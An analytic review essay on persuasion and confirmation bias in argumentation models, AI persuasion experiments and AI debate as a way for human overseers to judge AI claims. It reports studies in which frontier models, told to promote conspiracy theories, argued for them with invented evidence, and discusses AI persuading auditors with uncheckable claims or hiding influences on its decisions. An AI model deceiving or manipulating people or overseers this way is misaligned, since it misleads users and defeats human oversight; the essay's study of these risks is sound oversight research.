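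In what argumentation theorists call an inquiry dialogue, participants look together for evidence for or against a hypothesis, and they don't need to take opposing sides. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents one for medical experts, human or artificial, who can ask one another to explain a claim, justify it or clarify a term. In an invented example, one expert diagnoses depression in a 48-year-old woman with fatigue and weight gain. Another points out that her dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease suggest an underactive thyroid. The first expert says this might be right and recommends testing her hormone levels. The dialogue ends with an agreed set of tests, whose results could show that either expert was wrong. Rago and colleagues' exchanges, by contrast, can end only in matching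 stances or continued disagreement.

### Other ways to model a biased listener

Rago and colleagues' simulated humans take in every argument and then give it less weight. Bias could instead keep a person from taking in an argument at all. Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, modelled bias this way in debates among several participants. After each round, a participant has a certain probability of learning a new argument if it moved the public result towards her own opinion, and the same or a lower probability if it moved the result away.

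The graphs contain only attacks between arguments. In the basic version, an argument's strength is 1/(1 + the total strength of its attackers). In one example, a participant knows a single argument against the claim, so the claim's strength for her is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The debate then adds a new objection to the claim and a rebuttal of the argument she knew. The claim's strength falls to 0.4 if she learns both, but rises to about 0.67 if she learns only the rebuttal. Two participants who started with the same opinion and watched the same debate could therefore end up on opposite sides because one of them missed the new objection.

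The two kinds of bias can have different effects even if they are equally strong on average. Suppose the doctor's fair score for the memory test is 0.7. If she always subtracts 0.2, her score is 0.5 and she never changes her stance. If she instead gives the test its full score 71% of the time and otherwise ignores it, her average score is also about 0.5, but she changes her stance in those 71% of cases. Stronger arguments would help in the first case, but in the second she may only need someone to make sure she has noticed the result.

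Kappes and colleagues' experiment on property prices is some evidence for the first kind of bias, because people remembered the opinions they underweighted. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues use their model to study what would happen if participants followed its rules, and don't claim that it describes real debaters.

Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, fitted their model to data from a 2017 online experiment. In the experiment, 1,078 people in Germany each read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity. They rated how persuasive each argument was on a scale from 0 to 8, and stated their attitudes before and after reading. They tended to find arguments for their own view more persuasive. In the model, this bias makes people more likely to adopt arguments for their view than arguments against it, and the parameter β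 sets its strength. The model with bias predicted the changes in attitude significantly better than one without it.

In this model, exposure to balanced arguments makes an attitude more moderate, but selective adoption of those arguments makes it more extreme. The moderating effect is stronger until β reaches a critical value, above which the polarizing effect is stronger. Banisch and Shamon estimated that the bias was below this value for gas and biomass, and above it for coal, solar power and both onshore and offshore wind. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so the estimates may not apply to the general population. Still, the differences between topics suggest that no single amount of bias, such as 0.2, will be right for every overseer and question.

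The choice of model matters most in long exchanges. In the Bayesian model, a long balanced exchange makes a biased listener more extreme. With *w* = 0.5, five evenly matched pairs of arguments took the doctor from 80% to about 98%. In DF-QuAD, such an exchange returns her almost to where she started. Suppose that her base score for depression is 0.6, and that every argument deserves a score of 0.7, but she marks those against depression down to 0.5. The strength of e is 0.68 after one pair but only 0.61 after five, because the support and attack totals are then both close to 1 and nearly cancel out.

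Both results follow from the formulas and are not evidence about people. In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) describe existing rules for computing argument strength as "weakly grounded in empirical data". They converted 600 written debates into graphs to learn a rule that predicts persuasion. Such a rule could make simulated listeners more realistic, but it would describe what persuades people, which can differ from what ought to persuade them.

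### Estimating what the listener believes

The machine in Rago and colleagues' model has to choose its arguments without seeing the human's private graph. The greedy machine picked the argument that would have moved the human most in about 36–38% of cases when there was no limit on how much it could say, and the counterfactual machine did so in about half. Better information about the human would help the machine choose.

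Suppose the machine has a new argument that Mr L's doctor will score at 0.5 after any bias. Its effect depends on where the machine adds it to her graph. These figures come from applying the DF-QuAD rule to her starting position.

| The new argument | Strength of e for the doctor (0.712 before) |
|---|---|
| supports a (memory problems point to Alzheimer's) | 0.528 |
| attacks b (he is sad and close to tears) | 0.528 |
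| attacks e (he has severe depression) | 0.564 |
| attacks d (depressed people forget things too) | 0.616 |
| attacks f (the possible overdose) | 0.632 |

Here, adding new support for Alzheimer's has about twice the effect of answering her objection about forgetfulness, which would be the obvious reply. The machine needs an estimate of her beliefs to identify the more effective reply.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, proposed a way to make such an estimate. Their method builds on work on dialectical reconciliation, an explanation dialogue meant to help a person understand an AI's decisions. The system lists the combinations of facts that the person might believe and at first treats them all as equally likely. When either side makes an argument, the system estimates the probability *p* that the person assigns to it. The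 system then divides *p* among the combinations that fit the argument and 1 − *p* among the rest, keeping the proportions within each group the same.

Suppose two of eight combinations fit the AI's first argument and start with a total probability of 25%. If the system estimates that the person considers the argument 67% likely to be true, the total for those two rises to 67%. The person then replies with an incompatible argument that she considers 90% likely. The combinations that fit her argument then total 90%, and the two that fit the AI's fall to about 8%. Under this rule, the most recent argument strongly influences the estimate, even if the person said something different a moment earlier.

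The system also has to convert people's stated confidence into a probability. Psychologists have found that people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Persona, a version of the system in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), corrects for this with two numbers estimated separately for each person from earlier rounds of the dialogue.

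The researchers tested both versions with an AI assistant that argued about whether an invented venue was suitable for a company event. Participants rated their trust or confidence in each argument and chose a reply from a short list. After each round, they ranked four views of the venue from most to least likely. The researchers compared this order with the system's prediction using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

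With 143 participants, the first version reached a correlation of at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, compared with 46–50% for simpler alternatives. For four items without ties, a correlation this high means the two orders were identical or differed only by a swap of two neighbours. A random guess would do this well one time in six. The system clearly learned something about people's views, but it often ranked them wrongly, and most of its success did not depend on the new features.

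Persona was tested with 184 participants over up to five rounds. It predicted people's rankings significantly better than two earlier methods in every round tested, and significantly better than the same update without the personal correction in every round except the last. It was not significantly better than the uncorrected update at predicting how strongly people believed particular arguments. The personal correction therefore seems to have helped estimate a person's general view, but it did not clearly help identify which argument they doubted.

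Average trust in the AI's arguments also rose during the first study, from about 0.51 to 0.66 for people who stayed for three rounds. Tang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the dialogue worked. But the venue was fictional, so no independent facts could show whether the added trust was justified. The study also had no comparison group that received poor arguments, and people might have come to trust those more too.

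In the first version, Tang and colleagues assume that people's statements about their confidence are consistent and well calibrated, and they leave biased judgments for future work. They also note that you can't tell from a single trust rating whether a person doubts an argument's premises or its conclusion. If the doctor gives the memory test a score of 0.5, she may doubt that it was carried out properly, or she may be marking it down because it contradicts her diagnosis. The machine should show her how the test was done if she doubts the procedure, but this would probably achieve little if she is protecting her diagnosis.

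The system can predict the doctor's final stance from the score she actually gave the test, whatever her reason for it. Correcting her bias also requires knowing what score she would have given the same test if it had supported depression, and none of these experiments measured the difference between the two scores. The researchers next plan to use their estimates to write more persuasive arguments, but an accurate estimate would help a machine argue for the wrong diagnosis just as much as for the right one.

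## Can a dialogue with one AI correct a false belief?

The machine in Rago and colleagues' simulations argued to persuade the human. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a dialogue meant to help a person understand why an AI system made its decision, even if she still disagrees with it afterwards. The two sides take turns and choose from four moves.

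| Move | Who may make it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the person | asks for the reasons behind the decision, or behind a premise the system has used |
| Support | the system | gives an argument for what the person asked about |
| Refute | either side | gives a counterargument |
| Understand | either side | acknowledges the other side's points, when there is nothing left to add |

The person always opens with a query. Neither side may repeat itself and both have a limited number of arguments, so the dialogue has to end. It ends when the person has no questions or objections left and makes the "understand" move.

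Suppose Mr L's doctor asks why the system diagnosed Alzheimer's disease, and it cites his poor result on a memory test. She objects that depression is making him forget things. The system replies that his memory problems began before his low mood, and when she asks for evidence, it cites a report from his wife. The doctor objects that his wife was living abroad at the time. The system has no answer, so both sides make the "understand" move and the dialogue ends.

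Vasileiou and colleagues give an example with the same structure and count it as a success. They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds. In the proof, after the dialogue, the doctor adds the system's premises to her picture of what it believes and removes whatever conflicts with them, including her objection about the wife. The diagnosis then follows from this picture. The proof doesn't require any of the premises to be true.

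This is a reasonable definition of understanding. The doctor now knows that the system's answer to her objection depends on the wife's report, and she can use that knowledge to reject the diagnosis. But if she revised her own beliefs in the same way, she would accept the system's conclusion every time, even after raising an objection it couldn't answer.

The researchers tested the dialogue with 97 people, who read a story about a new cleaning robot called Roomie that was offline although its app showed "connected". After the opening question, "Why are you disconnected?", 49 people got a single explanation, based on what the system assumed they already knew. The other 48 could choose follow-up questions and objections from a list and stop when they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what had gone wrong. People who had the dialogue got 2.60 right on average,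 compared with 0.30 for those who got the single explanation, and were more satisfied (3.57 compared with 2.94 out of 5).

Each question had four options, so someone guessing at random would get one right on average. A score of 0.30 suggests that the single explanation left out much of what the questions covered, or that the story made wrong answers look right. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a dialogue works better than a written explanation containing the same facts. Participants who asked Roomie more than one question scored 3.02, compared with 1.18 for those who asked only one, but they chose how much to ask, and the more interested ones may have asked more. Roomie's explanations were always correct, so the study could not show whether the dialogue helps people notice a wrong one.

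### What people change when they accept an explanation

Understanding an explanation can also change more than the belief it was about. The usual principle in theories of belief revision is that people should change their beliefs as little as possible to make them consistent again. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, tested whether people do this. Participants read, for example, that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, that a certain woman was worried, and that she concentrated without difficulty. The smallest change would be to give up the claim that she was worried. But when 62 people explained such puzzles in their own words, they questioned the general rule instead in 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify.

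In a second experiment, 60 people received an explanation, such as that some people have ways of coping with worry, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. In 92% of classifiable answers, they made more than the smallest change. However, the explanations all described exceptions to a rule, so altering the rule was the obvious response. Adding one exception counted as a large change. The researchers also told participants that the explanation came from a trustworthy source. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which beliefs people revise than of how readily they accept a correction.

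If the doctor accepts an explanation of why a tearful man may not be depressed, she may also judge her next tearful patient differently. This helps if the explanation is right, but a wrong one could mislead her about later patients too.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a language model could correct beliefs that people already held. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received their evidence and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the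 model about something else.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% after the dialogue and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Belief in fifteen other conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points on average. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that the method also works on antisemitic theories.

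These detailed figures come from the original version of the 2024 paper. Costello and colleagues issued corrected data in September 2026, which reduced the number of believers in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044. In the summary of the corrected data, the reduction in belief is still about 20% and still lasted two months.

For an overseer, the size of a change in belief may matter less than whether it changes her verdict. In the first experiment, 27% of the dialogue group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% of the dialogue group still thought the theory at least as likely to be true as false. If they had been overseers deciding whether to approve the claim, most would probably still have approved it, though with less confidence.

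### Did strong beliefs resist?

If confirmation bias were strong, the surest believers should have given the model's arguments the least weight. Costello, Pennycook and Rand instead found a U-shaped relationship between the strength of the original belief and the size of the effect. Allowing for this pattern explained only another 0.2% of the variation in how people's beliefs changed. They estimated that belief fell in every subgroup of participants, by about 7 to 21 points, which fits the evidence that corrections seldom backfire.

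Importance had a clearer effect than certainty. The more important a theory was to someone's view of the world, the less the dialogue changed their belief in it. Among people who gave the highest importance rating, the dialogue's estimated effect was 5.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 11.4. This looks more like motivated reasoning than like bias from confidence alone. People with less trust in institutions or in generative AI also changed their beliefs less.

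A smaller fall in points doesn't necessarily mean that someone gave the arguments less weight. The published averages for the first experiment imply that people in the dialogue group started at about 82 and finished at about 65. If we treat their ratings as probabilities, which is a rough approximation, the dialogue divided their odds by about 2.5. The same evidence should lower an unbiased person's belief by very different amounts, depending on where she starts:

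| Belief before | Belief after dividing the odds by 2.5 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 22 points |
| 82% | 65% | 17 points |
| 95% | 88% | 7 points |

An experimenter might mistakenly blame confirmation bias when the surest believers move only 7 points, even though they gave the evidence the same weight as everyone else. The study also couldn't measure *w*, the weight people give to contrary evidence relative to supporting evidence, because the model never argued in favour of a theory. The study shows that people with strong beliefs can respond to contrary arguments, but not that they respond as much as they should.

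### Facts, rapport or trust in AI

A dialogue might change a person's mind because of the facts it contains, because she likes the other party and feels understood by them, or because she believes an AI is more reliable. The best evidence on the first two explanations comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments involving almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy and then discussed it by text with either a frontier AI model or a human. The humans included champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the researchers didn't tell people which kind of partner they had.

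The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI models also wrote longer messages, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. Their messages appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI's messages about as short and slow as the debaters', its 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

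The limit reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. On a 100-point scale, people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Across thirteen groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied mainly on facts.

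This suggests that information persuaded people more than rapport did. The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so its effect cannot be attributed to any one of them, and there are only thirteen averages. But when the researchers analysed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion.

People don't have to think they are talking to an AI for such dialogues to work. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told their participants that they were talking to one, while Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell theirs, and both found large effects. The conspiracy dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI more, but they also worked on people who trusted it very little.

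Factual claims may have persuaded people whether or not they were true. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to the science news service Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The policy conversations contained many more mistakes, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

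Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may persuade people a little further, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. They cannot distinguish between these reasons with their data. If the third is right, a system could persuade an overseer by adding claims that she has no time to check.

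An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models with 76,977 people. Extra training raised the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different prompts raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

Among people who answered again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the average effect of talking to an AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The conspiracy study found no fading after two months, but it covered different topics and the wait was shorter. Fading does little to protect an overseer, because she usually gives her verdict soon after reading the argument.

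### The same dialogue in favour of a false claim

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned a model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

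| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | Share of false claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
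| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

Standard GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it. If we treat all the theories as false, it moved people 12.9 points toward the truth when it argued against a theory and 11.9 points away when it argued for one. These people therefore showed almost no discernment on average, despite the large shift when the model argued for the truth.

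Large changes in belief were more common when the first model argued against a theory (16% of people moved at least 40 points) than when it argued for one (7%). The truth may therefore have some advantage in producing large changes, although it had none on average.

People did not become more wary of the AI when it promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than when it argued against the theory (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said that it told them more they hadn't heard before. They also found it more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the arguments against a theory seemed less friendly because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that refuted one was challenging their judgment.

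In these experiments, people heard arguments in both directions, which allows a comparison that the 2024 study lacked. But their beliefs were close to the middle of the scale, at 55 on average in the first experiment, so they had little to confirm. The 2024 participants had strong beliefs but heard only contrary arguments, so neither study directly tests confirmation bias.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of the theories by roughly two-thirds, while its effect against them stayed about the same. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and belief fell by 14 points, which explains some of the reduction. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

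Even accurate claims could mislead people. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A model can mislead by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context, much as a one-sided selection from Mr L's file could mislead his doctor. An overseer who checked every sentence of such a conversation would find few errors or none.

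GPT-5.2, the one model missing from the table, mostly refused when instructed to raise belief in the theories. It usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false. So a capable model can resist instructions to mislead people, but the other three frontier models followed them in about 90% or more of conversations.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have used false information, then gave them a second conversation in which another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the four frontier models, people who had heard arguments against a theory also had a corrective conversation, which didn't undo their change of belief. The second AI therefore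 removed the effect of bad arguments without removing that of good ones. However, it had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, so it knew that the first AI was allowed to invent evidence. Someone overseeing a real system rarely has that information.

People were also more cautious about what they would tell others. In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the dialogue. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for the theory from Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, the share rose by about 9 points, but neither rise was statistically significant. An overseer who has to sign a written verdict might be similarly cautious, though the study didn't test this.

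### How much depends on the system's aim

If the same method can correct a false belief or create one, its value depends on how often the AI argues for the truth. Standard GPT-4o moved people 12.9 points towards the truth when it argued for the truth and 11.9 points away when it argued against it. An AI with the same effects would move people towards the truth on average if it argued for the truth more than about 48% of the time. For GPT-4o instructed to be accurate, this threshold is about 29%.

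Most useful systems are right much more often than that, so they should leave their users better informed on average. But an overseer's job is to catch the cases in which the system is wrong. An AI that was right 95% of the time and argued like standard GPT-4o would still make the other 5% of its answers more convincing by almost 12 points each. An honest but mistaken system may argue less persuasively than one allowed to invent evidence, but these experiments didn't test this.

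Participants in these studies resemble overseers in some ways. They read fluent arguments by a capable system, most were not experts on the topic, and they had only a few minutes to decide. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. If overseers are similar, trust will make them easier to both correct and mislead, and regular experience with AI may protect them a little.

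The main difference is that these people were judging claims about the world. Journalists and researchers have published a great deal about the moon landing and immigration policy, and a truthful AI can draw on it. An overseer may instead have to decide whether the AI itself is honest, or whether it did the work it reports. Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk, but none of their experiments involved it.

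Trust also works differently when the question is about the AI itself. Someone who trusts a system's account of the moon landing can check it against other sources. But if she is asking whether the system is trustworthy, her trust in it is the belief she is supposed to be testing, so giving its arguments more weight because of that trust would be circular.

Suppose the doctor asks the system whether the name of Mr L's clinic influenced its diagnosis. An honest system that wasn't influenced by the name would say no, and so would a system that relied on the name and was hiding this. Because a "no" is about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of about 1), it shouldn't change her view of which is true, however many supporting claims come with it.

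## Does hearing two AIs argue opposite sides correct more false beliefs?

In the conspiracy experiments, a single AI could move people about as far towards a false claim as away from it, and nobody else in the conversation could object. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable AIs debate, so that each could object to the other's claims. If one AI shows Mr L's doctor only the six items in his file that favour depression, the other can win by showing her the six that favour Alzheimer's. The proposal depends on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an AI trained to win debates should do best by arguing for the truth.

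Debate might reduce confirmation bias because a doctor hears evidence against her diagnosis that she would never search for, but she also hears a new argument for her diagnosis and gives it full weight. We can use the model with the weight *w* to compare debate with consultancy. Suppose that Mr L has Alzheimer's, that the best case for Alzheimer's should multiply the odds of it by 6, and that the best case for depression should divide them by 2. In consultancy, the doctor hears one of these cases, chosen at random, while in debate she hears both.

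| Doctor | Belief in Alzheimer's before | After consultancy (average) | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, unbiased (*w* = 1) | 20% | 36% | 43% |
| Wrong, biased (*w* = 0.5) | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Right, unbiased (*w* = 1) | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Right, biased (*w* = 0.5) | 80% | 85% | 94% |

Debate helps doctors who are already right, biased or not, because they never hear the case for depression on its own. Among doctors who are wrong, it helps only the unbiased one. If real overseers are like the biased doctors, debate should protect true beliefs better than it corrects false ones. However, the calculation leaves out rebuttals. An opponent could weaken the case for depression by exposing a flaw in it, which could also help the biased doctor who is wrong.

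### Judges with no view to defend

The early experiments with human judges used questions about stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help judges answer them. The judges could skim the story for a limited time, so the debaters knew only a little more than they did. Michael and colleagues kept the story from the judges and allowed more rounds. Their judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers thought more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in the debates, but not those in the consultancies. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for a baseline without debate.

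Accuracy can be converted into discernment only when the AI argues for the right answer half the time. Accuracy is then the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones she rejects, so discernment is twice the accuracy minus 100. For Michael's judges, this gives 68 points in debate and 48 in consultancy. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a study of AI judges, reports a measure that treats verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" separately, because one-sided consultancy can make judges agree more and accuracy alone can hide which kind of mistake they make.

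The judges in these experiments had no settled beliefs about the stories, so the good results show that debate can give people information they lack, but not that it can overcome a belief they already hold.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 judges in the United States who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about topics such as the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. The judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and GPT-4o played every debater and consultant.

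| | Right before | Right after | Discernment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 40 points |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 20 points |

The last column applies the conversion above and is not in the paper. By this measure, judges were about twice as good at telling right answers from wrong ones after a debate as after a consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues report that judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. These differences don't show how much either group improved from its starting accuracy. The text gives a *p*-value of 0.2 for the sceptics' difference, so chance could easily explain it, although a figure caption describes it as significant.

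The figure is larger for mainstream judges partly because they did badly in consultancy, where their odds of a correct verdict were 0.70 times the sceptics' odds. In debate, the two groups were about equal (odds ratio 1.10). A direct test of whether debate changed the effect of prior beliefs was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

Sceptical judges could be right about one claim and wrong about the next, so the test of whether debate corrects false beliefs is how often judges changed a wrong first answer. Among judges who were confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no sign that debate corrected more of these errors than consultancy did.

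How, then, did debate lead to better verdicts overall? The consultancy results, rearranged by the judge's first answer, suggest an explanation.

| Judge's first answer | Ended right when the AI argued for the right answer | Ended right when the AI argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | 74.7% | 18.9% |

If the AI argued for each side equally often, consultancy corrected about 47% of the judges' wrong answers but made about 31% of their right answers wrong. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. If it also corrected 47% of wrong answers, it must have made only about 16% of right answers wrong. If it had made 31% of right answers wrong, as consultancy did, it would have had to correct about 71% of wrong answers, more than twice the share of confident errors that it did correct.

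So debate probably helped mainly by stopping judges from abandoning right answers. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that debate reduces harmful reversals of belief. The model of the biased doctors predicts roughly this result, but the figures are too uncertain to show that bias was the reason.

### Did judges examine agreement less closely?

The earlier figures for judges' discernment, about 9 points when the AI agreed with their first answer and 24 points when it disagreed, were calculated from the same consultancy results. Comparing them mixes the effect of agreement with differences between the claims.

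If an AI agrees with the judge and is wrong, she is wrong too and may lack the knowledge to notice the error. If it disagrees with her and is wrong, she already has the right answer and perhaps good reasons for it. She could therefore be better at rejecting the second argument even if she examined both equally closely.

Discernment looks very different when the sessions are grouped by the judge's first answer. It was 39 points for judges who began with the right answer and −6 points for those who began with the wrong one. The second group, who most needed help, ended with the AI's answer slightly less often when it was right than when it was wrong. But this comparison is also flawed, because someone who simply dislikes changing her mind will look discerning if she starts out right and undiscerning if she starts out wrong.

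To separate these effects, the researchers would have to compare judges with opposite views who heard the same argument about the same claim. Because they assigned the AI's side at random, they could make some of these comparisons with enough sessions per claim. Without these comparisons, the gap in discernment may arise because judges scrutinize arguments for their own view less closely, but that is not the only plausible explanation.

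### What the debaters said, and a second topic

Rahman and colleagues also used two language models to classify how the AIs argued. Both models classified the use of conflicting evidence as heavy for 67% of claims in debate and 43–56% in consultancy, depending on the judge's beliefs and whether the consultant was right. Appeals to empathy, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare in both formats. Judges in debates therefore seem to have heard more evidence against each position, as supporters of debate assume. The classification does not show whether that evidence was accurate.

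The published version adds a study of claims about climate change, in which consultants chose which side to argue, as in open consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4–10 points across the two topics. The 10-point advantage comes from the COVID-19 results, so the climate advantage was presumably nearer 4. A 4-point gap could easily arise by chance in a study with 448 sessions of each kind. A smaller advantage on climate claims would not be surprising, because a consultant that can choose its side has less reason to argue for a falsehood.

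### Claims about unfamiliar technologies

The experiments by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, used a newer model and a different kind of belief. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general view, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit those views. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

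The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges started with the false general view. Each judge chose one of two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, took part in a single debate or consultancy, and then answered again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. They wrote at the same time in each round, so neither had the advantage of speaking last, and they did not know what the judge believed.

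Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028) but did not improve with consultancy. Carro and colleagues say that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. The percentages imply that 92 people judged these debates, and that 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, so at least 15 of the 54 who started with the wrong statement switched to the right one.

The rise of 16 points probably overstates what debate can do. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, whereas the consultancy group started at 51%. Debate could therefore have raised its group's score towards 50% just by making people unsure enough to guess again. The debate group's final score was 57.6%, but the figure for judges in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, so the result is not clearly better than guessing. With so few people in each group, it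 is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's final 48.75%.

In two other experiments in the study, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Adding them to the first group gives about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This calculation, which is not in the paper, reduces the improvement to about 10 points but makes it much harder to attribute to chance. The final discernment of about 17 points is still far below the 40 points in the COVID-19 debates. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, although the shorter debates may have given judges less information.

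Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. In one experiment, judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The *p*-value was 1.0, but it was adjusted for the many tests the researchers ran, so it does not prove that there was no transfer. They point out that final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered about the debated statement itself. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from about 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is wide enough to be consistent with no transfer at all.

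In the comparison most relevant to confirmation bias, accuracy improved by about 4 points more among judges who were less confident at first than among those who were more confident, whichever confidence cut-off the researchers used. This fits the idea that confident people resist correction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Confidence after the debate was more informative. Across the debate and human discussion experiments, 61% of judges ended with the right answer, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but only 28% of judges were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

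### Several judges instead of one

Another way to deal with one person's bias is to ask several people. Carro and colleagues grouped individual judges' answers and counted them as votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant, and these were the highest final scores for human judges.

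However, voting exaggerates whatever tendency the individual judges have, without making the debates themselves more effective. If three judges vote independently and each is right 47% of the time, the majority is right about 46% of the time. If each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right about 66% of the time. An individual improvement of 14 points becomes a group improvement of 20, close to what the study found.

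Taking a majority vote among overseers helps if debate gives most of them a better than 50% chance of being right, but hurts if a shared bias keeps them below that. For example, if three doctors trained together and all tend to suspect depression when the cause is something else, their majority vote could be wrong more often than one doctor's judgment.

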